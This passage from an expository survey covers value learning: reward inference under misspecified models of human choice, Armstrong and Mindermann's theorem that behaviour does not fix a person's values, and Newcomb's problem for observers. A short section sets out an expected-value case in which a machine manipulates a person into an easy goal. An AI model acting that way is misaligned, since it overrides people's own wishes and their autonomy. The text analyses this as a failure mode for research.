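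Later work has removed much of the drawback of using a network. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) skip the planner and train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples in which the rewards are known. The network scored close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' test. On simulated robot tasks, it could learn from arbitrarily bad demonstrations, provided they carried information about the goal. With enough data, the method makes the best possible use of any kind of behaviour, including gestures, without a theory of how people choose.

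However, the behaviour must be of the same kind in training and in use, and someone has to know the rewards in the training examples. An experimenter can create such examples by paying people to reach a particular square. A machine that learns people's biases this way may be wrong about how they choose a career, a choice for which nobody can supply the true rewards.

Another approach is to assume only a limit on how far each person falls short of the best behaviour. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, discard every reward function under which anyone would fall short by more than their limit. With several people, the remaining reward functions can come close to those that make the best policy optimal, even if none of the people acts nearly optimally. The method needs no theory of why people make mistakes. But a limit that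 is too strict may exclude the true reward function, and one that is too loose excludes very little. To set the limit for a person's whole life, we would need to know how badly they are doing by their own values, which is much of what the machine is meant to infer.

### How much error is tolerable

Since no model of human choice will be perfect, value learning needs small errors in the model to cause only small errors in the inferred rewards. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that small errors sometimes cause large ones. In their example, a person who may prefer low or high numbers picks a number between 0 and 1. The machine observes one choice, say 0.9, and infers that the person prefers high numbers. But suppose people who strongly prefer low numbers are a billion times likelier than the model assumes to pick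 a number within a tiny interval around 0.9. The interval is so narrow that this hardly changes their overall behaviour, but it makes the observed choice strong evidence that the person prefers low numbers, the opposite of what the machine inferred.

Hong and colleagues can construct a person of this kind for any set of observations in any environment with a continuous range of actions. The person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the model, but the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. They consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to fall exactly on the actions the machine happened to observe.

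They also prove a more encouraging result for people whose choices respond smoothly to rewards. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for instance, raising the reward for chocolate should not make them switch to vanilla. The precise condition is strong log-concavity, and under it

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error of the model.

The model's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model gives every action its true probability and grows as the predictions get worse. The constant c is larger when the observed choices distinguish more sharply between reward functions. The formula limits the square of the error in the reward, so reducing the model's error a hundredfold makes the limit on the reward error ten times smaller.

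Hong and colleagues apply this to people who discount the future differently than the model assumes. With four possible actions, rewards between −1 and 1, a true discount factor of 0.89 and an assumed one of 0.90, their formula gives an upper bound of about 7.3 on the model's error. A model that gave all four actions equal probability would have an error of at most 1.4, so the bound is too loose here to be reassuring. The formula does imply that the error vanishes as the two discount factors come together.

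Their experiments offer better evidence. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players, then had a machine infer the pad's position from the imitator's play. The machine used models of the player that ranged from a nearly perfect pilot to the imitator itself. The closer the model was to the imitator, the better the machine located the pad, and no small error in the model caused a large error in the inferred position. But the only unknown part of the reward was a single number, the pad's position, which the experimenters had chosen for the players.

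When rewards are less restricted, the theoretical results are much less encouraging. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows exactly which errors different assumptions tolerate. If the machine assumes that people always choose optimally, it tolerates none. If it assumes Boltzmann errors and only needs to find the best policy, it can handle anyone who, in each situation, picks the truly best action more often than any other. If Alice truly prefers the cafe, she doesn't meet this condition, because she usually goes in when she reaches the donut shop's door. To rank all policies correctly, that machine can be wrong only about how noisy the person's choices are.

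Even a tiny error in the discount factor removes the guarantee. Suppose a machine assumes a factor of 0.90, and the rewards it infers include two extra terms, +900 for entering a park and −1,000 for leaving it on the next step. At 0.90 these cancel, since 900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0, so the machine's model predicts the same behaviour with or without them. If the true factor is 0.91, they come to 900 − 0.91 × 1,000 = −10, a penalty for visiting the park that reflects nobody's preferences. Terms a hundred times larger would fit the behaviour equally well and produce a penalty of 1,000.

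Errors about how the world works have the same effect. If a machine's model gives a lottery ticket a 1% chance of winning, adding a reward of 99 for winning and −1 for losing doesn't change its predictions, because the average is zero. If the ticket really wins 2% of the time, the average is 1, and the machine has inferred a liking for lotteries. Again, both amounts could be scaled to any size.

The 2022 result required the inferred rewards to give exactly the right best policy, so it left open whether a small error might do only a little harm. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, answer this by measuring the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the two rank all policies alike. They find that if the discount factor or the model of the world is even slightly wrong, there is no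 guarantee that the inferred reward is less than 0.5 from the true one, and 0.5 is already a very large distance. Estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely, so a machine is unlikely to get the factor exactly right.

They also find that small errors in the observed behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred rewards, under any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the rewards. This is partly because people with weak preferences act almost alike, whatever they prefer. Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, someone who values tea 0.01 more than coffee chooses tea 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75% of the time. The distance used to compare rewards ignores their overall scale, so it counts these two people as complete opposites, even though it would hardly matter to either of them if a machine choosing their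 drinks confused their preferences.

The optimistic and pessimistic results differ mainly in which reward functions they allow. Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a single reward function, and in their experiments the reward depends on one unknown number, so it cannot include hidden terms like those in the park. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, so their guarantees have to cover the worst one that fits the data. They acknowledge that allowing fewer reward functions may avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true one is still included. That condition is reasonable when the unknown is the position of a landing pad, but nobody knows which reward functions would be safe to exclude when the unknown is everything a person values.

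### People who are still learning what they like

All these methods treat the person's behaviour as the product of a fixed policy, but people change how they act as they find out what they enjoy. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a viewer who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. A machine that weighted every choice equally would mistake the early experiments for preferences.

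Such a viewer can be described as a no-regret learner, whose average regret, or shortfall from always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. A machine can learn this viewer's favourite by guessing each time that the most recent choice was the best. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the machine's total regret is at most 1 more than the upper limit on the viewer's. For example, if the viewer's total regret after 10,000 films is at most 100, the machine's is at most 101, or about 0.01 per film.

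The machine cannot learn the rest of the viewer's preferences in this way. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this using the example of someone who picks the same option every time. A viewer who watches only thrillers might like all films equally, or might value thrillers at 1 and everything else at 0. Either way, the viewer has no regret and makes the same choices forever. The difference matters when no thriller is available, or when a machine has to decide whether a slightly better thriller is worth giving up all the comedies.

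A viewer whose choices approach the Boltzmann formula reveals more, because they keep watching other films at rates that depend on how much they like each one. If the viewer learns quickly enough, a machine that knows β can recover the relative values of all the options from how often the viewer picks each one. In a typical case, its average error over 10,000 choices is about a tenth of its average error over 100. The guarantee is weakest for options the viewer rarely picks.

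So apparent mistakes can be useful evidence. *Human irrationality*, a 2021 paper on reward inference, makes the same point about bias. It describes a person near a dangerous hole with a prize on either side. A rational person moves away from the hole regardless of which prize is larger, and so reveals nothing about which one they want. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and goes for the larger prize, which reveals their preference.

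To use such evidence, the observer has to know which bias the person has, and measurements of bias can mislead. Psychologists often study learning by fitting a model called Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of each option's value and moves it part of the way towards each new result. When they fit this model to people's choices, the estimates seem to move further after good news about a chosen option than after bad news. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) reports the same apparent bias in the choices of a simulated agent that learns by Bayes' rule and has no bias. A machine that corrected for this supposed bias could misread the preferences of someone who had reasoned well.

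An observer sometimes cannot tell whether a person is biased, no matter how long the observation lasts. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves that a person with a certain kind of fixed bias can produce exactly the same sequences of actions as an unbiased person in a suitably rescaled environment. Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the person already believes. The paper proves that an observer can distinguish a person with this bias from an unbiased one by intervening with a series of trials in which no action earns a reward.

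## Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour does not determine a person's reward

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation still cannot tell what the person wants without assuming something about how the person chooses. An experimenter who can intervene learns more than one who only watches, but even running every possible trial would not remove the need for such an assumption.

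They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, the procedure that turns rewards into behaviour. If π is the person's policy, then

p(R) = π.

The planner p contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer knows the policy π and has to work out both p and the reward function R, which is like knowing that two numbers add up to 10 and having to name them. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any π and any R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. They prove this by choosing the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour therefore rules out no reward function.

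This ambiguity is worse than the one in drivers' rewards. In that case, the observer assumed a particular planner, such as the Boltzmann formula, and could narrow down the rewards by watching people in new environments. In Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, the policy already covers every environment, so further observation cannot narrow down the rewards.

Conversely, any planner that can produce the policy will produce it for some reward function. For a perfectly rational planner, this is the familiar claim that all behaviour maximises something. That claim would be equally true of someone who took every action from a randomly generated list, so it is not evidence that people have goals.

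### Three explanations of one cigarette

Suppose a person always smokes when offered a cigarette at a party. Many people would say that the smoker cares more about health than about smoking but gives in to a craving. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three other kinds of explanation, which they call degenerate because anyone can build them from the person's policy alone.

| Planner | Reward for smoking | Reward for declining | What a machine maximising the reward would do |
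|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: smokes whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Anything, since nothing matters |
| Greedy: takes the action with the higher immediate reward | 1 | 0 | Make sure the person smokes |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lower immediate reward | −1 | 0 | Make sure the person declines |

All three explanations predict that the person smokes, so all three fit. The same method can explain everything a person does in their life. The greedy explanation gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for everything else. The person never makes a mistake under the indifferent and greedy explanations, but every action is a mistake under the anti-greedy one.

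### What the wrong reward can cost

A cautious machine that can't identify the reward function might look for a policy that does tolerably well under all the candidates. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove a limit on how well this can work when the machine's reward signal may be wrong in any way. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to human behaviour, which they treat as a distorted signal of what people want.

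A policy's regret is how far its return falls short of the best possible return. Whatever policy the machine follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

The proof pairs each reward function R with its reverse. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the machine acts for ten steps. If a state's reward is 0.8 under R, it is 0.2 under the reverse, so any policy's returns under the two functions add up to 10. Take the R with the widest gap between its best and worst policies, and suppose the best earns 9 and the worst earns 1. Under the reverse, the best return is also 9, because the policy that earned 1 under R now earns 10 − 1.

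A machine whose policy earns 6 under R earns 4 under the reverse, so its regret is 3 if R is right and 5 if the reverse is right. The two regrets always add up to 8, the largest regret possible, so one of them must be at least 4. A machine that commits to R has no regret if R is right, but if the reverse is right it earns 1 and has the full regret of 8.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a house robot that gets its highest reward reading when it stands in the shower. Water may have short-circuited the sensor. But if any reading can be wrong, the reward for baking cakes might be the false one, and the robot cannot determine which reading is wrong. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a simpler case, in which one of two states is valuable and the machine cannot determine which. Its best option is to alternate between them, which loses half the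 attainable value.

The bound describes the worst case, not the likely one. Everitt and colleagues do not find it surprising, because a signal that may be wrong in any way has no connection with the truth. Anyone with a reason to think R more probable than its reverse can expect to do better. The obvious reason would be that simpler explanations are more likely to be true.

### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

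Armstrong and Mindermann measure how simple something is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They compare the complexity of the policy with the complexity of the explanations that fit it.

Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy has a million bits. We can turn any program for a planner and reward function that fit the person into a program for the policy by adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. If that instruction takes 100 bits, no explanation can be shorter than 999,900 bits, because adding the instruction would give a policy program shorter than a million bits. We can also turn a program for the policy into the indifferent explanation by adding "follow this policy whatever the reward" and a reward of zero. If these additions take 200 bits, the indifferent explanation needs at most 1,000,200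 bits, which is within 300 bits of the shortest explanation possible. The greedy and anti-greedy explanations also take few extra bits to build from the policy.

Even if someone found a way to exclude these three, a reversed version of the right explanation would remain. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

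If the smoker values their health but gives in to cravings, the reversed account is that they value illness but have a planner that works against their wishes, which keeps them fairly healthy the rest of the time. Both accounts predict the same behaviour, but they imply opposite kinds of help. The reversed account adds only two minus signs, one on the reward and one on the planner.

Two extra minus signs could still matter. If they take ten bits, a prior that halves the probability for each bit makes the reversed account about a thousand times less likely. But the right account may be the one with the minus signs. A program can record how bad things are and have the planner minimise the total just as easily as it can record how good they are and have the planner maximise it, so which version is a few bits shorter doesn't depend on what the person values.

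The complexity results also assume a programming language in which the conversions, such as turning a policy into an indifferent planner, need only short programs. Armstrong and Mindermann call such languages reasonable, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. A program's length in two languages differs by no more than the length of a program that translates between them, which can be arbitrarily long. In a specially designed language, the single symbol 0 could stand for the right explanation while every other explanation needed an enormous program, but designing that language would require already knowing the right explanation.

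Other measures of simplicity are little better at ruling out these explanations. A measure that also counts running time might exclude the greedy explanation, which is slow because its planner has to evaluate the whole policy once for every available action, but it would not exclude the indifferent one, whose planner never uses the reward. A limit on the complexity of the reward function alone still allows the indifferent explanation, whose reward is zero, and a limit on the planner alone still allows the greedy one. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three explanations, but one that uses the indifferent recipe in some situations and the greedy recipe in others could meet the requirement.

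### Whether the right explanation could be the simplest

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the right explanation is longer than the degenerate ones, but they label this a conjecture, and nothing above proves it. For them, the right explanation is one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, which nobody can yet define formally.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such an explanation has to include the exact size of every bias. In an anchoring experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what these people want has to include how much of each price was due to bias. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between people, and within one person. They cite Slovic and Tversky's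 subjects, some of whom changed their minds about Allais's lotteries after reading an argument. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to values and have not found one.

A critic can accept all this and still deny the conjecture. The right explanation may be very complex, but so is human behaviour, and only their relative complexity matters. If people's brains combine something like a planner with something like a reward function, the shortest program for their behaviour may do the same. The degenerate explanations would then be slightly longer, because each would contain that program plus a few extra instructions. Physics seems to support the critic. Physicists trust simplicity to lead them to real laws, even though we could describe the universe without laws by listing every event as an "initial condition".

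But physicists can also test their laws by predicting the results of new experiments. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can already predict everything the person will do, so no further experiment can test how the observer has divided the policy into a planner and a reward function. The conjecture remains open, and the critic's argument does not rule out the reversed explanation, which would be about as short as the right one.

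### Christiano's easy goal inference problem

The AI researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion without a theorem. In his "easy goal inference problem", a machine has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. It has to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers this problem far from solved, even for a person making fairly simple decisions in a toy world.

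Machine learning normally improves a model by making its predictions more accurate. Even a perfectly accurate model of a person would let a machine imitate that person but not outperform them, because a model can predict behaviour without identifying which parts of it are mistakes. Christiano therefore calls the model of human error "the main affair". He doubts that this model would be any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour.

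Some tasks avoid the difficulty. Rawat and Rust note that certain predictions about untried economic policies are the same under every reward function that fits the data, so an economist who needs only those predictions doesn't have to choose between the functions. Christiano says that in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, people are close enough to rational for a simple model of their errors to work. He does not expect such a model to work for designing a city or running a company.

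He also warns that progress in cognitive science may not settle what a person "really" wants. Scientists who understood the brain much better might conclude that the question is badly defined.

### Normative assumptions

Yet people work out what others want all the time. Armstrong raised this puzzle in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an earlier essay on the same result. Almost everyone agrees that paying more for wine because of the digits in a social security number is a mistake, and that paying more for better chocolate is not.

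Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the theorem applies to people too, so people must share assumptions they did not get from observing behaviour. They call these beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational "normative assumptions". They see this as a case of the philosopher David Hume's argument that facts about what is do not by themselves imply what ought to be.

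Every method of inferring rewards makes such an assumption. The Boltzmann formula is a demanding one because a person would have to know the exact value of every option to follow it perfectly, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out. Schwarzer and colleagues' method introduces the assumption through the known rewards in its training examples.

In *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, Armstrong argues that people widely agree in how they interpret one another because their brains have a common evolutionary origin. His main example is a company that wants to remove clickbait from a social network. Clickbait is roughly whatever people click on but would not, in the end, want to see. Programmers pick the first examples, label the doubtful cases and correct the system's errors, relying at each stage on their own sense of what users really want. A detector for photographs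 of dogs would approximate a fairly objective category, but with clickbait, each correction that looks like fixing a bug may add some of the programmers' own values.

For clickbait, this may do little harm, because programmers and users mostly agree about which clicks are mistakes. Agreement is weakest in cases like Allais's lotteries, where careful people disagree about whether a choice is a mistake. Agreement also doesn't show that a judgement is correct, since people with similar brains could all misjudge someone in the same way.

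Normative assumptions matter most for a machine that can change people. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that could manipulate a person into pursuing an easy goal. Suppose it assigns a 1% probability to the new behaviour reflecting what the person values. Leaving the person alone is worth 10. Manipulation is worth 2,000 if the new behaviour reflects their values, because the machine can choose a goal that scores very highly, and nothing if it doesn't. Manipulation then has an expected value of 0.01 × 2,000 = 20, so the machine manipulates the person. This is the same weakness that Pascal's mugger exploits, except that the machine itself chooses the large value. An assumption that firmly rules out coerced behaviour as evidence of preference would prevent this. The machine cannot derive that assumption from the person's policy, which only describes what they would do under coercion.

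### Speech, brains and values already known

The theorem still applies when a machine takes the simplest approach and asks people what they want. The philosopher Travis LaCroix, in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that a machine cannot be robustly aligned with human values unless it can communicate in language. He may be right that language is necessary, but the theorem shows that it is not enough, because speech is also behaviour. The policy already includes the person's answer to every question, and a planner that makes someone lie about their wishes fits those answers as well as one that makes them tell the truth. The machine must also assume that people usually mean what they say. That assumption is modest and often correct, though the smoker who says "I'm happy as I am" may be an exception.

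Brain data goes beyond the policy, so the theorem does not directly cover it. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who holds a full house in a poker game against Bob. Only an unlikely hand of four tens would beat her, but Bob is betting very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to please Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he will. The two motives have exactly opposite rewards in this hand, but both lead her to call.

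If we could read the program that Alice's brain runs, we could check whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But we would have to know which part of the program represents the cards and which represents winning, and those parts aren't labelled. In an online exchange with Armstrong, the researcher Steven Byrnes asked whether even a perfect model of the brain would help without a rule for translating brain states into beliefs, preferences and biases.

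A much simpler machine shows why such a rule involves a judgement. Armstrong's earlier essay describes one that presses button 0 until an outsider presses X, and then presses button 1 instead. If pressing X is like coercive brain surgery, the machine's true reward is for pressing button 0. If it is like releasing someone from tiresome social obligations, the true reward is for pressing button 1. If it is like changing which button the machine enjoys, the true reward is for pressing whichever button it currently presses. We know the machine's entire program, but we cannot work out from it which interpretation is right.

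A person's known values may help a machine infer others. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that people care about many things they never get a chance to show through their behaviour. Most people do not want a scorpion in their bedroom tonight, though few have ever run away from one. We can infer this from their wish to stay healthy, but utility functions do not record such connections.

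De Font-Reaulx proposes calculating the value of an outcome as any value it has in itself plus the difference it makes to other things the person values. Suppose Miriam gives having flu a value of −10 and not having it a value of 0, and believes that a vaccine would cut her risk from 20% to 5%. Being vaccinated is then worth

(0.05 × −10) − (0.20 × −10) = 1.5.

A machine that knows that Miriam dislikes flu can therefore predict that she will want the vaccine, even if nobody has ever offered her one. It can also infer from her getting vaccinated that she dislikes flu.

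This extends a machine's knowledge of what people value, but the machine has to start from some values it has inferred correctly and assume that people pursue them sensibly. These assumptions are needed because reversing every value preserves the connections between them. If Miriam gave flu a value of +10, the vaccine would be worth −1.5, and a planner that always sought the lowest-valued outcome would still have her vaccinated. De Font-Reaulx treats the ambiguity of behaviour as a separate problem, on which researchers have made some progress by modelling how people interpret one another. He also leaves open what a machine should do when a value rests on a false belief. If someone smokes only because they think it hardly affects their health, the machine can infer both what they want now and what they would want if they knew more, but it still has to decide which to serve.

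### Assumptions absorbed from human text

Language models may already have the assumptions that the theorem calls for. Human writing often describes what people did and explains why. A model can learn from it that a father who misses an open goal against his five-year-old probably meant to miss, while a professional who misses one in a cup final did not, without anyone having to write a theory of error. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett argues that OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 was fairly good at extracting preferences from human data. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant instead of what they literally said. Barnett concludes that it was probably on the way to identifying human values about as well as people do.

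This would not refute the theorem. *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning* restates the result as the claim that nobody can deduce how humans understand one another merely by observing humans. Writing is also behaviour, and a model trained only to predict text learns what people say about motives. Somebody still has to assume that what people say is mostly true and that the model's answers are evidence of what a person wants. But that is a far smaller assumption than a complete list of human biases. If it is good enough, the theorem is a much smaller practical obstacle than it seemed in 2017.

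Critics of Barnett's essay reply that answering everyday questions was never the hard part. A model may know that someone in labour needs to get to hospital, but a machine that maximises a function needs that function to stay correct in situations nobody has written about. The critics also distinguish between what people say they value when asked and what those people would endorse after long reflection. A model that reproduces ordinary answers gives only the first. Another objection is that users can write prompts that make a model abandon its apparent values. This is a reason to doubt that the model will act on human values, but not a reason to doubt that it can describe them.

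Choices that no familiar motive explains are a harder test for language models than ethical questions. *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024) gave a language model a decision maker's past choices and asked it to recommend options in new problems. The decision makers followed a model of disappointment aversion, in which disappointing results count for more than they would under expected utility. The language model reliably learned some kinds of preferences but persistently failed to learn others. Newer language models may do better, but the failures show that a model that answers sensibly about familiar motives may still infer the wrong preferences from a particular person's choices.

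Armstrong's essay on clickbait gives a reason to expect this kind of trouble to recur. If human assumptions about preferences are a collection of evolved habits instead of one natural category, there is no single obvious way to extend them to new situations. A system that relies on them will go wrong in those situations, and its programmers will have to repair it with further assumptions of their own.

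## Newcomb's problem and an observer who does not know how the person decides

A machine can misread the values of even someone who makes no mistakes, if it is wrong about how that person weighs the consequences of a choice. Philosophers disagree about how a rational person should do this. Their standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first described in print in 1969.

In the version of the problem in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected the person to one-box, and left it empty otherwise. She has gone away, and nobody can change the contents.

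| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

### Three ways to decide

Causal decision theory considers only what a choice causes. If q is the probability that the opaque box is already full, one-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever q is.

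In evidential decision theory, the value of a choice also depends on what the choice is evidence of. If someone one-boxes, the predictor probably foresaw it, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) notes that agents who follow the evidential theory almost always leave as millionaires, while agents who follow the causal theory almost never do.

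Causal theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that evidential reasoning clearly fails in other cases. In one imaginary case, smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. An evidential reasoner who would enjoy smoking gives it up because smoking would be a sign of the lesion, even though giving it up does not prevent cancer.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory to avoid both results. A person who follows it treats the decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would be best. The predictor's model of the person computes nearly the same function, much as two calculators on opposite sides of the world give the same answer to a sum. If the function's output were different, the prediction would probably have been different too, so the person one-boxes. The lesion does not compute this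 function, so the person smokes.

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) defends the causal theory by asking how anyone could build such a predictor. At these stakes, the evidential theory recommends one-boxing once the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, and a predictor could reach that accuracy using ordinary statistics about people. Neal thinks two-boxing is clearly right against a predictor that works this way. Near-perfect prediction would require simulating the person's thoughts. The person could then be the simulation, whose choice determines what goes into the box, so the causal theory would also recommend one-boxing.

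### How people split

Nozick found that almost everyone thought the answer was obvious, but that people divided almost evenly over what it was and each half thought the other was being silly, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem*. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 31% of the 1,071 who answered the question favoured taking one box, 39% favoured taking two, and 31% gave some other answer, as PhilPeople's *Survey Results* show. Among 48 decision theorists in the same survey, 21% favoured one box and 73% favoured two, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*.

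Non-philosophers have usually preferred one box. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* lists three earlier results: 74% of 652 *Scientific American* readers who wrote in, 17 of the 19 people in MacCrimmon and Larsson's 1979 study, and 65% of 40 people in a 1992 experiment. The paper also reports two experiments in which a game show offers a person $1,000, and a machine has already paid them $1 million if it predicted that they would refuse. Refusing is equivalent to one-boxing. In the first experiment, 85% of 99 people refused the $1,000, but in the second, only 34% of 92 people did.

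The researchers had made three changes. They explained that the machine gathers its information before the show, asked comprehension questions about wrong predictions as well as right ones, and recruited people through a different website. They suspect that the questions mattered most, because they drew attention to whether the money was already there. But the researchers made all three changes at once and excluded about 70% of participants from each experiment, mostly for failing checks, so the cause is uncertain. Whatever the cause, a machine that infers what people value cannot assume that everyone follows the same decision theory, or that a person will choose the same way when the problem is described differently.

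### A machine that watches a one-boxer

The forum essay *Problems integrating decision theory and inverse reinforcement learning* describes a hypothetical machine that infers values by watching people face Newcomb's problem. The machine assumes that people reason causally, so when someone takes only one box and leaves $1,000 behind, it infers that this person prefers less money.

The Boltzmann formula shows how large the error can be. Suppose a person one-boxes 90% of the time, and let w be the value they place on each $1,000, with β = 1. A machine that assumes causal reasoning thinks that two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more, so it solves

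1 / (1 + exp(w)) = 0.9,

which gives w = −2.2. If the machine assumes evidential reasoning instead, it thinks that one-boxing is worth $979,000 more, so it solves

1 / (1 + exp(−979w)) = 0.9,

which gives w = +0.0022. Both machines predict the person's choices perfectly, but the first would help by making the person poorer.

Adding a third option, to take nothing, only partly corrects the first machine's inference. The person prefers the opaque box to nothing, so they can't simply dislike money. But a simple liking for money doesn't explain why they left the $1,000, so the machine has to infer another motive, such as not wanting to feel greedy for taking both boxes.

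The essay considers several repairs. In one, the machine could treat the choice as a decision about what kind of person to be, since one-boxers end up richer. This gives the right answer for the one-boxer because it in effect assumes functional decision theory. But the same machine would think that a two-boxer had given up about $979,000, and would conclude that the two-boxer disliked money instead.

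The machine could instead infer each person's decision theory along with their values. It would need to observe more than one kind of choice, since evidential and functional reasoners both one-box. The smoking example distinguishes them, if we assume the person likes both money and smoking.

| Decision theory | Newcomb's problem | Smoking example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Two boxes | Smokes |
| Evidential | One box | Gives up smoking |
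| Functional | One box | Smokes |

Without that assumption, the table does little to show how the person decides. A causal reasoner who dislikes money and smoking would behave like the evidential reasoner, and one who dislikes money but enjoys smoking would behave like the functional reasoner. A decision theory is part of the planner, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies here too.

Asking people about their reasoning may not help much either. Causal theorists such as James Joyce distinguish what a person should choose from what they should be glad to learn they chose. A two-boxer who had forgotten their choice should hope to learn that they had one-boxed, since they would then almost certainly be rich. In the second experiment of *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, only 5 of the 61 two-boxers said they would rather learn that they had one-boxed. People who choose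 as the causal theory recommends may therefore not think about the choice as its defenders do.

Reading the person's internal evaluations would be more direct, but according to the essay this is circular, because the original problem is to work out which evaluations express the person's true utility.

The remaining repairs rely on ordinary choices, where the three theories usually agree. A machine could learn only from simple situations, but these may not reveal everything a person cares about. It could also average over many situations, on the assumption that few of them resemble Newcomb's problem. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, thinks that similar situations are common. A self-interested worker gains by staying out of a union and enjoying the benefits it wins. But if other workers think alike, the worker's decision to join is evidence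 that many others will join too. Neal argues that choices such as voting in a large election are only loosely analogous to Newcomb's problem. Neal's analysis also uses the usual assumptions about voters, which exclude most people's actual motives. Seeing someone vote does not show a machine whether they did it out of duty or because they took their own vote as a sign of what like-minded people would do.

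A one-boxer who knows about the machine might start taking both boxes to teach it that they like money, if its future help is worth more to them than the million. The machine's presence would then change the behaviour it was supposed to learn from.

### Trading beliefs against utilities

Suppose the machine does know which decision theory the person follows. It may still be unable to tell what they believe from what they want. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a version of expected utility theory in which people rank events, such as "I go swimming and get cramp", and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms. Broome sets out Bolker's result that many pairs of probabilities and utilities represent the same ranking. If P(A) is the probability of an event A and U(A) is its utility, we can replace them with

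new probability = P(A) × [cU(A) + d]

new utility = [aU(A) + b] / [cU(A) + d].

The numbers a, b, c and d must meet three conditions. First, ad − bc must be positive. Second, cU(A) + d must be positive for every event A. Third, cU(A) + d must equal 1 when A is certain to happen, which keeps the total probability at 1.

Demski's *Probability is Real, and Value is Complex* gives an example with two paths and two equally likely worlds. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to badlands full of bandits. In Right World, the left path leads to a swamp and the right path to a pleasant village. The person hasn't yet decided which path to take, so each combination has a probability of 0.25. The last two columns use a = 1, b = 0, c = −0.5 and d = 1.

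| Event | Probability | Utility | New probability | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path to the city | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 | 2 |
| Right path to the badlands | 0.25 | −1 | 0.375 | −0.67 |
| Left path to the swamp | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.3125 | −0.4 |
| Right path to the village | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.67 |

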